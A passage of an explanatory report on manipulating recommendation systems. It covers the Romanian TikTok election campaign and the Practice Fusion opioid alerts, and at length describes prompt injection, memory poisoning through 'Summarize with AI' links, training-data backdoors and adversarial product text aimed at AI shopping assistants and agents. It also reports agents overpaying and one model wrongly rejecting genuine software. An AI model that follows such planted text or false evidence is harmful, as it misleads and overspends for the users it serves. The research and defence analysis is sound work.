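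The instructions on Telegram are well documented, and TikTok confirmed some of the resulting activity to the Romanian authorities. The effect on the feed is an inference from the SRI's observations that the accounts were active and that Georgescu became more visible. The SRI's note doesn't compare videos that received coordinated comments with similar videos that didn't.

### Twenty-five thousand accounts or eighty-three

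The size of the network matters a lot in an example like the one above, and the figures for it in the SRI's own note differ enormously.

| What somebody counted | Number | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts in the network associated with the campaign | 25,000 | SRI |
| Accounts that put #CG11 in all their videos | 1,183 | TikTok |
| Accounts among those 1,183 that existed only to promote Georgescu | 76 | TikTok |
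| Accounts that posted the emoji comments | 83 | TikTok |
| Subscribers to @propagatorcg on election day | 1,088 | SRI |
| Subscribers to @propagatorcg a week later | 5,005 | SRI |

TikTok and the SRI counted different things, so their numbers don't strictly contradict each other. But TikTok told the authorities that most of the 1,183 accounts belonged to real people who voluntarily posted in favour of Georgescu. The 83 accounts left 2,912 comments, about 35 each, and Georgescu's official account was responsible for 23 percent of them. In the invented example, 83 helpers would get a lukewarm video past the first test but not the second, while 25,000 would get it past the fourth.

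The SRI gave little evidence that the 25,000 accounts it identified were fake. It stressed that each had its own IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and treated this as a deliberate technique because bots usually share equipment. But real supporters using their own phones would also have had separate addresses. The sudden activity on 11 November is more suspicious, although many people only start posting about politics when an election is near. Most of the Telegram channel's growth came after the first round, when Georgescu was national news, so its later size is a poor guide to its strength before the vote.

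A TikTok official told the European Parliament on 3 December that the company had removed 66,000 fake accounts and 10 million fake followers in Romania before the first round, and further networks afterwards, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. Those totals cover far more than the accounts TikTok linked to Georgescu. Like Amazon's figures for deleted reviews, they include only the fakes the company found.

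TikTok had told the authorities about a network connected to Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet, that targeted users in Romania and Moldova. Whether Russia ran the Georgescu campaign is much less clear. Veridica's *It's official*, which firmly blames Russia, acknowledges that the files do not name the state behind the campaign and that the case depends on similarities to earlier Russian operations. Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence* (2025) argues that the files contain no evidence of Russian interference. Who ran the campaign matters for Romania's security, but a feed responds to coordinated comments in the same way wherever they come from.

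### Who paid

The payments are better documented than the accounts. Georgescu declared that he had spent nothing, but TikTok confirmed that a Romanian user called "bogpr" paid $381,000 between 24 October and 24 November to users of accounts promoting Georgescu. Some of the payments came after the campaign had legally ended. The SRI put the user's total donations on TikTok at more than a million euros. It also reported that a South African company had emailed Romanian influencers an offer of €1,000 to distribute a video, and that other influencers found the work through FameUp, a website that matches influencers with advertisers.

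But later that December, the Romanian investigative site Snoop reported that tax officials had traced the money for the #echilibrușiverticalitate videos to the National Liberal Party, a mainstream party with its own candidate in the race. The party denied paying to promote Georgescu, and the agency it had hired claimed that someone had hijacked the campaign. The influencers may therefore have thought they were promoting civic virtues in general, while other people's comments linked the videos to Georgescu. The Liberals also considered the annulment necessary, according to PISM (2024), a Polish foreign-policy institute.

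This weakens the idea that one foreign operation controlled everything, but not the finding that voters saw political material without knowing it was paid for. When a viewer enjoys an unlabelled advertisement and shares it, the engagement is genuine, but the viewer has been deceived about who paid for the video. Better detection of fake accounts would not have caught this part of the campaign, but proper labels might have.

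### Did it decide the result?

The argument that the network won Georgescu votes starts with the timing. The network became fully active on 11 November. According to the polls in the SRI's note, he had less than 1 percent at the beginning of November, 6.2 percent in polls taken between 15 and 20 November, and 10.6 percent on 20 and 21 November. He had no party behind him and little visible campaign outside TikTok. By PISM's count, the TikTok accounts working for him had more than 8 million followers combined, although many people probably followed several of them and some followers may have been fake.

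The margins were also small enough to make an effect plausible. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of Prime Minister Marcel Ciolacu, who came third. He would have missed the runoff only if he had lost roughly one in six of his votes, or fewer if those voters had switched to the two candidates behind him. Lasconi beat Ciolacu for second place by only 2,740 votes, so even a weak campaign could have changed who came second by taking slightly more votes from one of them than the other.

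But the polls are hard to interpret, because Georgescu's share more than doubled between the last of them and the vote three days later. Either a huge number of voters decided that weekend or pollsters had been missing his supporters. If pollsters had been missing them all month, his support began rising earlier and grew more slowly than the polls showed, and the coincidence with 11 November is less striking. He also already had some followers, who had set up Telegram groups for him in September 2022.

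Šlerka and Stănoiu (2024), in *How TikTok Almost Won the Presidency for Romania's Far-Right Candidate*, attribute part of the candidate's success to other social media and paid advertisements.

The rerun is probably the best evidence that many of these votes reflected real preferences. In 2024 Georgescu and Simion together won about 37 percent. Six months later, with Georgescu off the ballot and TikTok under intense scrutiny, Simion alone won 41 percent. The comparison is imperfect because the annulment made Georgescu famous and angered many of his supporters. Still, if fake comments had created most of Georgescu's vote, more of it would probably have disappeared under that scrutiny.

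Before the planned runoff, the campaign group Global Witness opened a few new TikTok accounts in Romania and found that the feed recommended far more videos in favour of Georgescu than of Lasconi. By then he had won the first round and was getting heavy news coverage, so ordinary interest could explain the difference. A better study would use TikTok's own records to compare the audiences of his videos with those of similar videos that got no coordinated help. That would still measure only exposure. To estimate the effect on votes, researchers would also need to know how people who saw the videos voted and how they would have voted without seeing them. People who already liked Georgescu were more likely to be shown his videos, so simply comparing how viewers and non-viewers voted would exaggerate the effect.

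On this evidence, the paid and unlabelled promotion seems likely to have won Georgescu some votes, and quite possibly enough to reach the runoff. There is much weaker support for the claim that fake accounts made him the winner by manipulating the recommender.

A court may not need proof that irregularities changed an election's outcome. The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, wrote in its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) that judges should cancel an election only in very exceptional circumstances, but it uses the lower standard that irregularities "may have affected the outcome". Courts had annulled presidential votes in Ukraine in 2004 and Austria in 2016, but over fraud or mishandled ballots. The Romanian judges acted on events during the campaign, whose effect on the vote is far harder to measure.

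The Commission declined to rule on the facts of the Romanian case. Romania Insider's *Venice Commission concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic* reads the Commission's principles as a rebuke to the court, because the court's decision breached most of them. OSW's *Romania* (2024), from a Warsaw research centre, also found the evidence vague and the procedure doubtful. One can accept that the campaign broke Romanian law and still think that cancelling more than nine million votes required a better account of what the campaign had achieved.

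### What European law requires of a recommender

The European Union's Digital Services Act places duties on platforms regardless of who attacks them. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including TikTok. At least once a year, the companies that run these services must assess the serious risks their services create, including risks to elections. The assessment must cover how the recommender contributes to these risks, as well as deliberate manipulation of the service, such as fake accounts and automated activity. The companies must then take reasonable and effective measures against the risks, such as testing and changing the recommender.

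The Act also requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations in plain language, and the largest must offer a version of the feed that doesn't use a profile of the user. Approved researchers can request data to study the risks, roughly the kind of data a proper study of the Romanian campaign would need. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act.

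This goes further than the American rule on fake reviews, which doesn't require a marketplace to look for fakes posted by others. But a company whose feed is manipulated can still have met its obligations under the Act, if it had assessed the risk properly and taken sensible precautions. The Commission could also find TikTok in breach without showing that the campaign gained Georgescu a single vote, so a decision against the company wouldn't settle whether the campaign affected the result.

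In December 2024, the Commission opened formal proceedings over TikTok's handling of election risks. Almost two years later it was still asking the company for evidence, as DailyBusiness.ro reported in *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026) ("The European Commission investigates TikTok over the Romanian elections"). It could, for example, examine TikTok's response to Romania's election bureau, which ordered the removal of Georgescu's unlabelled material on 20 November 2024. TikTok confirmed on 22 November that it had blocked the posts in Romania. The SRI found that some electoral content remained available there on election day.

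The Commission has moved faster on other complaints about the same feed. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, concerns "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. The Commission provisionally concluded that TikTok had failed both to assess and to reduce this risk to mental health. TikTok can reply before any final decision. Two earlier findings covered addictive design and the protection of minors. These harms are easier to investigate in one respect, because the Commission can study how the feed works today, while in the Romanian case it has to reconstruct a few weeks in 2024.

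### Views without viewers

Two years after the Romanian vote, fake engagement appeared in the campaign for the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. According to The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026), it began on 11 and 12 September, when 16 videos appeared in at least eight posts on X. In the videos, which carried the CNN logo, AI-made versions of actors urged people not to vote for Democrats. Researchers at Antibot4Navalny, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, traced the posts to a network they call Matryoshka, after the Russian nesting doll.

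On 16 October Bloomberg reported that the operators were using "an army of bots to inflate view counts", as quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026). According to Meduza's summary of Bloomberg's findings, *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026), a clip could collect up to 200,000 views in its first hour and then stop gaining views completely, with hardly any likes or reposts.

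The inflated view counts do not seem to have brought many real viewers. If X's recommender had counted the views as a sign of interest and spread the clips, the counts would have kept rising after the bots stopped, and a few of the new viewers would have liked or shared the clips. X ranks posts by predicted reactions, and a view alone is weak evidence that a post will get any. The Telegram organisers in Romania asked for comments, hashtags and shares, which at least resemble genuine interest.

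Earlier research on Matryoshka reached a similar conclusion. The Odessa Journal reports that analysts at ISD, a research institute that studies disinformation, found TikTok videos with ten times more likes than views. Matryoshka's posts on the social network Bluesky averaged less than one like. The operators may have other uses for high engagement counts, such as impressing whoever pays them or persuading journalists that a clip has gone viral.

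Other Russian operations may do better. On 20 October, a false accusation of sexual assault against a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas appeared on X. Researchers attributed it to a different network, Storm-1516. One post gathered more than 1.3 million views, though the count alone can't show how many people watched.

Fake engagement remains easy to buy. In its latest test, NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, bought more than 100,000 fake interactions from commercial providers, delivered by over 30,000 accounts on seven platforms. The platforms removed just over half of the identified accounts, their best result so far. Outsiders may find it harder to judge whether this activity reaches anyone. In *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* (2026), the disinformation researcher Renée DiResta examines a claim that Ukrainian strikes on the Russian technology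 company Yandex had silenced Russia's bots. She found that the evidence didn't support it, and that platforms now share so little data that such claims have become harder to check.

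## Planted instructions in AI assistants that recommend products

The campaigns on TikTok and X needed many accounts because those feeds rank posts by how people react to them. An AI assistant that recommends products also reads what sellers write about those products, so one well-placed text may change its recommendations.

When someone asks an AI assistant to recommend a kettle, its software collects product descriptions, reviews or web pages and combines them with the request into one long text. A language model then writes the answer from this text. The model has learned to follow instructions in ordinary language, which makes prompt injection possible. Developers can label which part came from the user and which from a website, but the model may still follow instructions in the website's part.

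The shopkeeper from the first section could plant text in four places. A doctored product description affects customers whose assistants read it while answering. A web page written to match common questions can appear in an assistant's search results. A note in an assistant's memory affects only one user, but can influence that person's conversations for as long as it stays there. Text in the training data can affect everyone who uses the model, until the developer trains a new one.

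### An expensive coffee machine for a thrifty shopper

Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, invented a catalogue of ten coffee machines and gave it to Llama-2, a language model that anyone could download. The imaginary shopper wanted an affordable machine. One of the ten, the ColdBrew Master, cost $199, and the model almost never recommended it. The researchers then added a string of characters, s, to its catalogue entry, and had a program search for the most effective string:

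choose s to minimise −log P("1. ColdBrew Master" | request, catalogue with s added)

The program began with a row of asterisks. In each round it replaced one piece of the string with another that, judging by the model's internal calculations, would probably raise the probability that the model listed the ColdBrew Master first. After 100 rounds the machine was at the top of the list. The researchers continued to 2,000 rounds, which produced a string that would look like gibberish to a shopper. When they ran the model 200 times with this string, the machine usually came first.

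The string's effect depended on the order of the catalogue. When the researchers shuffled the products, the string improved the machine's rank in only about 40 percent of runs and made no difference in nearly all the others. When they also shuffled the products during the search for the string, they found one that was much more reliable.

This attack required access to the model's internals, which companies don't give to users of commercial assistants. The experiment also assumed that the model would always receive the doctored entry.

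### Getting through the search

Like LinkedIn's feed, a shopping assistant narrows the choice in stages. Search software retrieves candidates, a reranker ranks them, and only the top few reach the model that writes the answer. Adding text to a product's description changes how well it matches a search, so a product with planted instructions may drop out before reaching that model.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, repeated seven published attacks with all these stages in place. For each of two kinds of search software, they used 200 real product searches from Amazon and doctored a product that normally ranked tenth. The final model received five products and recommended three. The table shows how often the doctored product was among the three, averaged over both kinds.

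| Text added to the description | Retrieval guaranteed | Real retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| String of the kind Kumar and Lakkaraju used | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Fixed command to the model | 43.5% | 14.8% |
| AI-written review | 55.0% | 46.8% |
| AI-written argument for the product | 49.5% | 53.5% |

The fixed command had little to do with the product, so it made the description a poorer match for the search. The AI-written argument repeated the shopper's query several times, so the search software ranked the product higher. The nonsense string failed even when retrieval was guaranteed, because the program had tuned it to influence the final answer and it had little effect on the reranker.

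Yin and colleagues' success rate of more than 50 percent may overstate how well the attack would work in a real shop. They chose a small model, Qwen3-8B, partly because it is easy to manipulate, and their system ranked products by title and description alone. Real shops can also use sales and ratings, which a seller can't change just by rewriting a description.

Even a few tags can affect retrieval. Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia (2025), in *Poison-RAG*, changed only the tags on films in a small MovieLens data set with 365 users and 3,079 films. They wanted to demote popular films and promote obscure ones. To demote film i, they looked for tags t with a high score:

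score(t, i) = log(P(t | obscure films) / P(t | popular films)) × similarity(t, i)

The logarithm is large for tags that are common on obscure films and rare on popular ones. The similarity term keeps the tag plausible for the film. The hit rate is how often the system retrieved a film that matched a viewer's real choices. Changing one tag per film lowered this rate from 32.3 to 30.2 percent for popular films and from 9.1 to 4.5 percent for obscure films, although the attack was supposed to raise it for obscure films. When the researchers drew the tags from one pool for the whole collection, the popular films gained instead.

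When Nazary and colleagues added AI-written descriptions and tags, one changed tag per film cut the hit rate for popular films from 37.5 to 19.8 percent, a much larger drop than without the added text. The researchers suggest that the added text offers a partial defence because films of middling popularity held up well, but the drop for popular films makes that optimism hard to justify.

### Fake evidence on the open web

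Some assistants search the whole web, where anyone can publish. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The researchers replaced the top one or top three real Google results with invented pages promoting a product or service, then checked whether the assistant recommended it. The percentages in the two right-hand columns are shares of the 44 questions.

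| Planted material | Average of 13 models | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden command to the assistant | 0.3% | 0% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false claims | 2.4% | 0% | 18.2% |
| False claim in the search summary only | 1.2% | 0% | 2.3% |
| Page from a fake institution | 14.2% | 0% | 27.3% |
| Three fake sources that agree | 24.8% | 2.3% | 72.7% |
| Fake authority, cited by a fake review and a fake forum post | 37.2% | 2.3% | 65.9% |

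False evidence often worked on these models, but hidden commands almost never did. Adding sources that seemed independent made the attack stronger, while repeating the same source did not. The choice of model mattered most. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the planted product, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended it in 12.5 percent of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 21.2 percent.

Even when the chain of fake citations didn't produce a recommendation, it moved the answer noticeably towards the product in 15 percent of cases. But the researchers themselves put the fake pages at the top of the results. A real attacker would first have to get them there, and the experiment doesn't show how hard that is.

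### "Summarize with AI"

Many assistants keep a memory, a set of notes about the user's preferences and projects that the software adds to later conversations. As *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) explains, the model receives these notes as trusted context. A planted note can therefore influence every request that retrieves it until someone deletes it.

In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were planting instructions in AI assistants as a form of advertising. Over 60 days of reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic, its security researchers found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services and recipe sites. The prompts were hidden in links, typically behind a website button labelled "Summarize with AI". The button opens the reader's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. It requests a summary of the page, as the reader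 expects, but also instructs the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive prompts were written to store whole passages of marketing copy in the assistant's memory.

The senders were ordinary businesses, not criminals, and one of them sold security products. Free packages such as CiteMET, which adds these buttons to a website, make the technique easy to use. Its promoters call it a growth hack, so some site owners may have seen it as another way to get noticed by search engines.

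Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many assistants stored the notes or whether anyone bought anything because of them. It reported that the attempts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported tricks no longer worked on its own assistant, Copilot. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical. The 31 companies in one firm's email data can't show how common the practice is across the web, though Microsoft suggests it is already widespread.

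Laboratory tests suggest that such notes can work. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), researchers planted false memories through the normal interfaces of ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 24 of 25 attempts on each. In tests of agents, meaning assistants that can take actions, a planted memory came up in 94 to 98 percent of requests close to its subject, but in only 13 to 18 percent of distant ones. When it came up in a relevant task, the models acted on it in 60 percent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 89 percent (Gemini 3.1) of cases. A planted note about kettles would therefore mostly come up when the user was shopping for a kettle, and the user would have little to notice at other times.

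The attack has to succeed at every stage, which lowers its overall success rate. When a separate program managed the memories, 3 to 66 percent of attacks on agents' actions worked from start to finish, even for closely related requests.

How the software stores its notes matters too. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, planted a single text in something an agent read, such as an email, and followed the agent through later tasks. They tested five memory systems on 155 series of tasks, and all five were vulnerable. Some planted notes also spread when an agent recalled and acted on them and the software saved a record of that action as a new memory. The tasks involved office work, travel, banking and workplace chat, so the results may not apply exactly to shopping.

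### A trigger in the training data

Ning, Fan and Li (2025) tested the kind of backdoor mentioned in the first section in *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations*. They added a trigger (a few characters, a word or a sentence) to some item titles and invented users whose final choice was always one of those items. The fake users' earlier choices were random or copied from real people, so only the trigger reliably predicted their final choice.

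The researchers poisoned 1 percent of the training data for LLaRA, a recommender that uses a language model to pick one item from a list of candidates. They did this with data on music, films and games. When they then added the trigger to a randomly chosen candidate, LLaRA picked that candidate at least 95 percent of the time. Before the poisoning, it had picked the marked item in the music data no more than about 7 percent of the time. The poisoning hardly changed its accuracy on ordinary lists, so routine tests would not have revealed the attack.

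In these tests, the marked item was always on the list of candidates. A real seller would have to get it onto that list separately. Ning and colleagues imagine an employee who plants the trigger and sells it to merchants. This would be easier for an employee than for an outsider, who must first get fake accounts past the company's checks.

Adding a safety instruction to the model's prompt had almost no effect on the attack. Rewriting every title worked. In one test on the music data, it reduced the attack's success from 99 to 4.5 percent, but it also reduced the recommender's accuracy from 50 to 30 percent. The researchers' own defence, P-Scanner, uses a language model trained to detect titles that contain something out of place. A second model generates new triggers for this training. In the same test, P-Scanner reduced the attack's success to zero, with accuracy at 41 percent. Accuracy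 fell less on the film and game data.

### What shopping agents choose

A shopping agent goes further than an assistant that only gives advice, because it can pick a product and pay for it. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop to find out what such agents respond to. Each page had eight products in two rows. The researchers made 500 random versions for each of eight kinds of product, varying the positions, prices, ratings and badges, and then estimated the effect of each feature with a standard model of choice:

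P(agent picks j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ)

Uⱼ is product j's total appeal, the sum of its features' effects. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge from the shop added 1.06 to Uⱼ, which multiplies the product's odds of being chosen by e^1.06, or about 2.9. A product with a 10 percent chance has odds of 1 to 9. With the badge, its odds become 2.9 to 9, or a chance of about 24 percent. The same badge would raise the chance to 20 percent with GPT-4.1 and to 43 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label would lower it from the original 10 percent to 8 or 9 percent.

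All three models favoured the top row, but they favoured different columns. Telling them to ignore position made little difference. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's bias switched from the bottom row to the top.

The researchers then had another AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agents, and told it not to invent features. This raised the product's share of purchases by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but a few had a very large one. For example, a phone case gained 23.6 points with Gemini.

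*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) tested dishonest sellers in a simulated market where agents for customers dealt with agents for restaurants and building contractors. Some businesses' descriptions contained fake awards, invented customer numbers, scare stories about rivals or planted commands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these manipulations. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the dishonest business when its description contained planted commands.

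All the models, including those that resisted manipulation, strongly preferred the first offer they received. They accepted it 60 to 100 percent of the time and hardly ever accepted the third. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, so a seller could do very well by replying quickly, without any deception.

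The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier. The results on planted commands are probably the most outdated, since hidden commands almost always failed when Chen and colleagues tested 2026 models.

### How well the defences hold

Microsoft says its own products filter out known attacks, separate the user's instructions from outside content, and let people see and delete what the assistant remembers.

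Separation is a good defense against planted commands, but it can't stop false claims. An assistant has to use some of what sellers write, such as how much water a kettle holds, and a fake review can influence its advice by the same route as a true specification. The "Summarize with AI" links also get around separation. They put the planted request in the box where users type, so it looks like the user's own instruction. An assistant could guard against this by asking the user before it saves anything from a link.

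When Chen and colleagues told models to check sources and watch for planted instructions, fewer attacks succeeded, but some still did. In their tests, the standard set-up of OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, made two models safer but made Gemini 3 Flash more likely to be misled by fake institutions.

A model can also become too suspicious. In a separate test about installing add-ons for agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the genuine OpenClaw in 8 of 10 cases with no attack present, but GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 accepted invented add-ons in 17 of 18 cases. A seller might also benefit if excessive suspicion led assistants to reject an honest competitor.

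Filters have trouble with persuasive text that contains no obvious command. Yin and colleagues tried three existing filters. The best, Prompt Guard, caught most fixed commands but almost none of the AI-written reviews and arguments, which were the most effective attacks. After the researchers trained it on examples of the attacks, it caught about 95 percent of doctored descriptions. They conclude that such attacks are easy to detect, but they tested the filter on the same kinds of attack it was trained on.

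False alarms are as much of a problem here as in the search for fake film raters. When one description in ten was doctored, about three in ten of the filter's alarms were false, which implies that it wrongly flagged roughly 4 percent of honest descriptions. If only one description in 1,000 were doctored, the filter would flag about 40 honest ones for each doctored one it caught.

*Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (2025), a follow-up to *Poison-RAG*, recommends checking where item text comes from. This would help against outsiders who edit a product's tags, but less against sellers, who are supposed to write their own descriptions.

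If an assistant lets users see its memory, they can remove a planted note that they recognise. They may not recognise it, because a note that names a website as a trusted source looks much like a preference the user might have expressed months ago. Deleting the note may not be enough, because Yang and colleagues found that agents can create further memories from it. The software would need to record where each note came from and which later notes depended on it.

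### Where marketing ends

The descriptions that Allouah and colleagues tested were meant to be true, and shoppers could read them. Writing such a description is marketing, even if it is written for a model. Kumar and Lakkaraju also regard their method as free of malicious intent, and compare it to search engine optimisation, the practice of adapting web pages to rank higher in search results. That comparison seems too generous, because their string gives shoppers no information about the coffee machine and works only by exploiting how the model processes text.

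*Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) limits its defence to attacks that exploit the model or the agent, and excludes misleading content that would also deceive a person. This limit is sensible for engineers, who can't make all advertising honest, but it excludes the fake institutions and fake agreement that worked best in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Those are ordinary fraud, like the fake reviews people write for refunds, and a technical fix for planted commands won't remove them.

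The companies in Microsoft's study are harder to classify. Their products may be good, and asking to be trusted isn't a lie. But the practice is deceptive because the assistant stores the company's request as the user's wish, when the user only wanted a summary. Microsoft compares the practice to adware, software that gets onto people's computers without their clear consent and keeps displaying advertisements. A company could avoid the deception by labelling the button honestly, so that readers knew they were adding the company to their assistant's trusted sources, but probably few readers would then click it.

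### Buying without asking

The shopper who asked for an affordable coffee machine and got a $199 one could still see the price and choose another. If an agent has permission to pay, the shopper might not see the price until the machine arrives. *AgentLAB* (2026) planted persuasive text in search results and on product pages while agents shopped. The agents' instructions didn't change, but the agents chose products that cost two to three times as much. One agent spent $49.99 after seeing a price of $13.71.

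Secure payment doesn't stop planted instructions from influencing what an agent buys. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) examines Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which uses signed records called mandates to show what an agent may buy. A dishonest merchant could put instructions in a product description and influence the agent's choice before it drew up the mandate. The signatures would still be valid, because they can show that nobody changed the order afterwards but not that the agent had a good reason for it.

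Agents also seem inclined to choose a product even when they don't have to. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), researchers had agents play customers of Amazon's assistant Rufus. The agents put something in the basket in 76 of the 80 sessions where they were free to buy nothing. They picked the same product as a human participant in only 1.3 percent of cases, though two people might also rarely agree in such a large shop.

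Bansal and colleagues see benefits in agents that help people decide instead of deciding for them, especially for expensive purchases. Asking for confirmation is useful only if the person has enough information to judge the purchase. If an agent shows only one kettle and an approval button, the person can't see that it passed over a cheaper one. The agent could also show the best alternative and identify which claims came from the seller.

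When people let AI assistants shop for them, their choices also become more alike. In Allouah and colleagues' shop, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the same Fitbit watch 45 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for the other two models. If millions of people used one model, a seller who found wording that worked on it could influence all their purchases. A marketplace that learns from sales would then treat those purchases as evidence that people like the product, and recommend it to customers who still choose for themselves.

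## Manipulated advice in clinical software

Unlike the sellers in the previous section, an opioid manufacturer in the United States paid the owner of the software it wanted to influence. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free software for keeping patients' records and made money partly by selling alerts to drug companies. The alerts were messages that appeared while a doctor had a patient's record open and suggested a question, a test or a treatment. Between July 2016 and the spring of 2019, a set of alerts about pain appeared roughly 230 million times. Practice Fusion later admitted that it had created them to increase sales of extended-release opioids, highly addictive painkillers that act over many hours.

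The details come from the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true. The drug company appears there only as "Pharma Co. X".

### An alert with a sales forecast

In 2013, the two companies began discussing a tool to help doctors check for a history of substance abuse before putting a patient on opioids long-term, but they didn't build it. By March 2015, the drug company was worried that doctors were prescribing lower doses. Practice Fusion modeled how an alert could affect sales and predicted 2,777 additional patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra revenue. An employee told colleagues to leave these figures out of the written proposal and go through them with the client instead.

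The contract took effect in March 2016. The drug company agreed to pay $815,100 for the alerts and $144,600 for an analysis of past records, which works out at less than half a cent each time an alert appeared. The parties also agreed that the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage the use of the company's own products. But the company's marketing department was paying, and its staff proposed changes they thought would increase prescriptions. At their request, Practice Fusion added extended-release opioids to the list of treatments. Its chief medical officer approved the addition despite lacking experience in treating pain or prescribing these drugs.

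The finished product had three alerts. Suppose a patient comes in with a sprained ankle in May and a sore shoulder in June, and rates the pain at five out of ten both times. The first alert encourages the doctor to record the scores. Since the patient now has two scores of four or more within three months, the second alert suggests a questionnaire about how severe the pain is and how it affects the patient. The third directs the doctor to make a follow-up plan and gives a menu of nine options in alphabetical order, from creams to surgery. The sixth option is opioid therapy, with extended-release drugs mentioned in brackets.

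The menu was misleading because it presented its options as equals, although nothing on it was false and the doctor could choose any of them. While designing the alerts, both companies read guidelines that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, had published in March 2016. The CDC told doctors to prefer treatments without opioids for chronic pain and to start with short-acting opioids if they used any. Doctors were to reserve extended-release opioids for severe, continuous pain in patients who had already taken opioids daily for at least a week. The menu offered extended-release opioids for moderate pain too, even for patients who had never taken an opioid.

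It is hard to tell how much the alerts changed prescribing. In December 2016 Practice Fusion told the drug company that prescriptions were shifting from short-acting to extended-release opioids. The Department of Justice also says that doctors who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who didn't. But the alerts appeared for patients in pain, so doctors who often saw them may have prescribed more painkillers anyway.

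The sales forecast is more informative because it shows how small an effect the alerts needed to have. It predicted 2,777 additional patients, about one for every 2,700 of the 7.5 million patients for whom the alerts appeared in their first five months. No doctor could notice an effect that small in their own prescribing.

The December presentation also showed that pain had decreased in only 39 percent of patients on extended-release opioids, the worst result of any treatment compared, although these patients may have been in the most pain to begin with. A lawyer for the drug company had doubts about the programme and considered pausing it. Practice Fusion collected documents for her review, but the documents didn't explain the commercial purpose, and the alerts ran for over two more years.

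### When the vendor is the attacker

In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. This included a criminal fine of $25.4 million and the surrender of the nearly $1 million it received for the pain alerts. The prosecution was the first criminal case against a maker of health-record software. The other $118.6 million settled civil claims, some of which had nothing to do with opioids. The civil claims covered thirteen more alerts that drug companies had sponsored, and false statements Practice Fusion allegedly made to get its software certified. Practice Fusion admitted the facts about the opioid deal, but the remaining civil claims are only allegations.

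Prosecutors agreed to defer the criminal charges on several conditions, including that an independent organisation approve any sponsored alert before Practice Fusion used it. That organisation later resigned. In August 2021 prosecutors warned Practice Fusion that it might have broken the agreement by failing to hire a replacement and by giving the first organisation too little access to information and witnesses. The two sides eventually resolved the dispute, according to a letter from the Department of Justice.

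The drug company didn't need any of the three methods that the shopkeeper with the kettle could use to influence a marketplace from outside. The alerts followed fixed rules, such as two scores of four or more, so there was no training data to poison and no model to mislead with a product description. Passwords and checks for fake accounts would not have stopped the company, because they keep out people who have no permission to change the software, and the company had permission through its contract as a client.

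A specialist who compared the rules with the CDC's guidelines could have found the problem. A label naming the sponsor might also have made doctors more careful, but Practice Fusion planned "unbranded" messages. Doctors, like viewers of the unlabelled TikTok videos in Romania, saw paid promotion without any sign of who had paid for it.

### False medicine in the training data

Newer clinical software often uses language models, which learn from text that outsiders can write. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack by planting false medical information in a popular training data set, changing only 0.001 percent of the text. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that the resulting models gave 4.8 percent more harmful answers to prompts meant to provoke them,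 and describes the attack as cheap and technically simple.

Language models process text in word fragments. In a training set of 100 billion fragments, 0.001 percent would be one million, or about as much text as eight novels. An attacker could plant that much by publishing it on websites from which the developer collects text, without breaking into the developer's computers.

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks. This is expected, because most benchmark questions concern subjects that the attacker has left alone. If five questions on a 1,000-question exam are about vaccines, and the poisoning makes the model get all five wrong, the score falls by half a percentage point, which could easily look like ordinary variation between models. A hospital would need to test the subject under attack, but it has no way of knowing which one that is.

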